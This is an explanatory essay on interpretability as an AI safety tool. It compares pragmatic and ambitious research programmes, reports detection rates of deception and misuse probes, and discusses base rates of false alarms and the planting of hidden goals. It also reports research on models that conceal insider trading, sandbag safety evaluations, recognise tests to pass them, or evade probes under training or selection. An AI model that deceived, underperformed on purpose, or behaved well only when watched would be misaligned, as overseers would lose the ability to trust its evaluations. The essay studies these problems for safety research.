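Barez and colleagues count pragmatic and ambitious interpretability among six orientations in the field. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations with few features. The team could not tell from better scores what the autoencoders were good for. It learned more from tasks with a checkable result. For instance, it had predicted that a detector built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

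The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, looks for a task on current models that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers his most ambitious vision for the field "probably dead". The case for the new programme doesn't depend on that view. Google DeepMind argues that partial understanding has already been useful, and that an additional researcher is likely to achieve more on concrete tasks than on full reverse engineering. It still considers full reverse engineering a reasonable bet for some people.

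In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that asking how research will pay off within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team giving his own opinion, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, while a proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding would help most where observing behaviour isn't enough, for example to tell whether a model behaves well because it has good aims or because it is waiting for a chance to pursue bad ones.

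Gao also expects future systems to be very different from today's. If people know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until the fault disappears can't tell when the fix is about to stop working.

Gao points to real progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They check a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values and seeing whether the model still performs the task. However, they get such simple circuits by training new models with few connections, and haven't done the same for existing models. Gao also acknowledges that every current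 technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

One reader of Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is attainable, because being certain of even one answer about a model would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it invalidates that answer. The reader said one difficulty is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a component that researchers have disabled.

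This is also a problem for targeted methods if anyone wants to use them to prove that a model never deceives. Finding signs of deception in one part of a model doesn't require understanding the other parts, but ruling out deception requires some argument about all of them. Google DeepMind's programme is therefore more convincing as a way to find problems than as a way to show that there are none.

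### Probes for deception and harmful requests

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. Researchers train it on examples that people have labelled, such as honest and deceptive responses. Because the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation.

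Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to detect deception this way in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they trained several kinds of probe on Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on situations that differed from the training examples, including one in which the model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe, was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated conversation.

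Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations unrelated to deception. At this setting, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still called this "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied a property that is easier to define, whether a user is asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Harmful and harmless requests can still look alike. For example, a student may ask how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, or a programmer may ask for a list of the weaknesses in some code. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short examples.

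The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones. They made long attacks by inserting a harmful request into a huge amount of ordinary code. They also had another model disguise short attacks as part of a story. The table compares four of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they simply asked to judge each prompt.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
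|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and ordinary tokens score −1. With 100 ordinary tokens around the attack, the average is 4.5. With 900,000, it is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

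Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If each ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a high score by accident, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one such token. As a compromise, the researchers selected a probe that calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

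An alternative, training an attention probe on long prompts, worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. No method did well on the disguised attacks. The selected probe missed more than twice as many of them as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, though it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest letting the probe decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8 per cent of the prompts, the combination scored better than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as heavily in the score as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. But the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

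### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive conversations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones. Suppose also that one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one.

If 100 of a million conversations are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them and flags 1 per cent of the honest ones will raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only 0.94 per cent of its alarms will be true. The same probe would look excellent in a test where half the conversations are deceptive, because about 99 per cent of its alarms would be true.

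Coverity's users easily began to ignore the tool when more than 30 per cent of its reports were false. To stay below that level while catching 95 deceptive conversations, the probe could flag only about 40 honest ones, or one in 25,000. Researchers couldn't establish such a low rate by testing the probe on a few thousand conversations.

A second check would help. Suppose a language model reviews the 10,094 alarms, keeps 95 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the probe. About 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are true. In practice, the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because both could misclassify an honest conversation that looks deceptive.

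A false alarm rate of 1 per cent might be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick second check, but it would be too high if an alarm suspends a user's account. The same rates would be much less of a problem in an audit of a few hundred suspicious conversations, where deception is more common.

### A hidden goal and a model that recognised its tests

Researchers cannot easily measure how often auditors miss a dangerous goal if nobody knows which models have one. Google DeepMind describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues that avoids this problem. One group of researchers used additional training to give a model a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. NIST similarly tested static analyzers on programs with deliberate bugs.

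Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders, though it has reduced its own work on them. An incomplete list of features can therefore give auditors useful leads, even if it can't support a claim about the whole model. But we can't infer from the discovery of one planted goal how often auditors would find a goal that had developed unintentionally. To measure false alarms, researchers would also need to test models with no hidden goal.

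Anthropic used the model's internals in a safety assessment before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Researchers led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic responded by changing the model's activations, which is called steering. They compared its activations on two prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

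In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses this case to argue for simple methods and concrete tasks. A direction from one pair of prompts worked better than the sparse autoencoders that the field had spent much effort on. The case is also a good example of targeted interpretability, because Anthropic needed to know about one property and had a very incomplete understanding of the rest of the model.

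But steering can have side effects, and Google DeepMind says the main difficulty is showing that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing awareness of the test. One way to check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size. If these also raised the rate to 8 per cent, the result would be weak evidence about evaluation awareness. The tests also put the model in situations chosen to provoke misbehaviour, so the 8 per cent does not estimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

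### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The C standard defines most of the errors that Astrée looks for, but nobody has defined deception precisely enough for a machine to check. A probe therefore learns whatever distinguishes the examples people labelled deceptive from those they labelled honest. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, and still miss real strategic deception.

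Olah gives an example from image classifiers. The layers before a network's dog-head feature have features for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on one of those layers can predict very accurately whether a picture contains a dog's head, even though the layer has no feature for one. Similarly, a deception probe might respond to talk of secrets or breaking rules, which often accompanies deception but can also occur in an honest answer about a crime novel.

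Programmers don't always have written definitions of the errors they look for either. Microsoft's experts disagreed about the rules for drivers, and Coverity's researchers had to infer many of Linux's rules from its code. But programmers could usually settle a disputed report by working out what the code would do. Whether a false statement from a language model is a lie or a mistake may depend on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to achieve, which interpretability researchers are still learning to identify.

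A programming language also defines exactly what each instruction does, so Astrée's rules can cover every possible result. The arithmetic in a neural network is just as exact, but the names researchers give its features are guesses about what they represent. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear instances of strategic lying. The labels may have been wrong, or the lying may have come from computation spread over many features. In insider-trading scenarios, by contrast, a Llama model's features showed some clear patterns that distinguished its responses. Labels may therefore be useful in some settings but unreliable in others.

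Astrée checks for a limited set of errors, but it examines every instruction that could cause one. The Gemini probes use activations from a single layer. Astrée's success shows that an analyzer can ignore what a program is for, but not that it can ignore most of the program and still give a guarantee.

Airbus's programs were also unusually well suited to analysis because they used only part of C and repeated a few patterns. Somani proposes making language models easier to analyze too, for example by replacing standard attention with a mechanism that is easier to verify. Gao's models with few connections are another attempt to do this. Google DeepMind has seen no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones. Restrictions are easier to accept for flight controls, which have a narrow and stable purpose, than for a product that people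 expect to help with almost anything.

Another difference is that a model can change in response to the detector. When Astrée finds an error in a C program, somebody edits the code, usually to remove the error. If a developer trains a language model to avoid a probe's alarms, the model may become more honest, or its activations may change so that the probe no longer detects deception. Both changes reduce alarms, so the training doesn't inherently favour honesty.

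One reader of Gao's essay thought that this limits how useful pragmatic interpretability can become, and hoped that a fuller understanding would be harder to evade. Another pointed out that a model might, in the worst case, encrypt its thoughts. The first reader also suggested that using a detector to choose between approaches is safer than training against it, because the model would take longer to learn to evade the detector.

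Selecting among enough versions of a model can still defeat a detector. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, all of them deceptive, and the detector has a 95 per cent chance of catching each one. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one version passes. A developer who reports that a model passed such a test should also report how many earlier versions failed it and whether anyone used the detector in training.
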